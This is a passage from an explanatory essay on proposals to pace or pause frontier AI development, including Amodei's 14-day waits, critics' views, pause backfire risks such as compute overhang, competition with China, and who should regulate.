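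During the delay, Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. This work could make its models harder to steal without slowing development much. But the number of fixes doesn't show how much safer the company is, since one serious weakness could matter more than thousands of minor ones.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and says Amodei is offering to slow to 85. He supposes that six more generations of models might take AI from the start of rapid self-improvement to extremely dangerous capabilities, in which case the six waits would add only 84 days.

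Lifland is more positive about the short wait, partly because it gives companies practice. But he thinks making the danger very small would take many years, more than the United States can gain by acting alone. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. Amodei believes careful choices can make the risks very small while development continues, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

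They also disagree about what to restrict. Amodei would block models that pass a capability threshold without better safeguards, while Lifland prefers to cap the computing power used for AI research. In August, his group had called risk assessment the ideal basis for regulation but warned that it needed more preparation. A computing cap is cruder, but a government could introduce it sooner and check compliance more easily.

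### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists a computing overhang among the ways a pause could go wrong. Companies would accumulate chips during the pause and then advance very quickly when it ended. The AI Futures Project worries most about an overhang if an international agreement were to collapse after several years, when much more computing power might be available. Its longer plan for such an agreement would let countries destroy one another's computing power to discourage anyone from breaking the agreement.

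In Gan's model, a one-year pause at the beginning lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points, even if safety research achieves nothing and the lab catches up quickly afterward. The risk falls because the first AI system is fairly safe to keep running and the lab later spends less time operating the more dangerous ones. A pause that begins after about the thirteenth month increases the danger. These results assume that the danger of each advance doesn't depend on how fast the lab makes it. If rushing makes people careless, catching up quickly could be much more dangerous than the model suggests.

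Keeping existing systems in use also keeps their dangers. In Gan's scenario, the first model has about a 0.2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in the first month of a pause, while the last model has about a 45 per cent chance. Bostrom has a similar worry about AI just short of superintelligence. A government that waited too long might therefore have to withdraw systems people already relied on, as well as stop the training of new ones.

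Pausing advances in AI capabilities might not help displaced workers much either. Lehr and Restrepo found evidence for slowing the adoption of automation without slowing its development, and slowing the most advanced systems does the reverse. If companies had to give customers more computing power, AI services might become cheaper and firms might replace workers sooner. A pause would give workers more time before AI learned to do other jobs, but those whose jobs it can already do would need separate protection.

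The indefinite pause that Bostrom fears is less likely if only one country pauses, since foreign competitors would pressure it to resume. A treaty among all the leading countries would remove that pressure. That would help while researchers need more time, but could become a problem if the treaty stayed in force after they no longer needed it. People would keep using existing models during a pause, but those models might never provide the medical advances that Bostrom's case for superintelligence depends on.

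### Competitors at home and abroad

Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI's suspension of training and evaluation in September hurt the company's competitive position. According to Infobae, they say the company had to decide without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. A common rule would reduce this problem, since no company would fall behind merely for being careful.

Such a rule could still change who makes money. Companies with many customers would continue to profit from their existing models, and Burry warned that slowing down would protect incumbents. But Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at the frontier, so smaller companies could keep training stronger models and catch up. A pause might leave more companies with similar models, competing on price and service. If rules covered every developer from the beginning, the current leaders would keep more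 of their advantage.

China presents a harder problem. The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies are four to eight months ahead, but it thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese progress depends partly on American work. Chinese companies learn from American research, train their own systems on American models' answers (a method called distillation), and may also steal models or technical secrets. Slower American progress would leave them with less to copy. If American companies used the time to improve their security, they might even have a larger lead when they reached the most dangerous capabilities.

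Part of the Chinese objection therefore seems fair. The Global Times accused Amodei of trying to preserve American dominance, and he does want to combine pacing with export controls on advanced chips and limits on China's remote access to data centres. He presents this as a way to gain time without letting an authoritarian state build powerful AI first. The Chinese government could easily see it as a proposal that China slow down and stay behind. An agreement might have to give China some of the economic gains, or at least reliable access to useful AI, in return for restraint on the most capable systems.

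The American government has also resisted slowing down. Donald Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. But his administration has taken smaller steps. It arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and the voluntary White House accord supports measures similar to Amodei's outside evaluators.

### Who would set the pace

Altman and Brockman say the labs shouldn't decide alone how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Their proposal still relies partly on measurements that the labs understand better than anyone else. Perplexity can be compared between models only under similar conditions, and it doesn't directly measure whether a model can deceive people or make a weapon. A company that helped choose the measure might favour one on which its own systems seemed safe.

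People could challenge the decision more easily if a government agency made it, but officials would have to make uncertain judgements about secret models. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputes while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still prefers government control to trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

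Amodei would also let American states adopt stricter rules than the federal government's and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points but considers Anthropic's safety standards far too low.

American voters would have some influence over an American agency, but most people affected by the technology live elsewhere. A patient in Kenya might lose access to a useful system because an American regulator judged it too dangerous, or face its risks because the same regulator approved it. An international agreement could give other countries a vote, though negotiating one would take longer.
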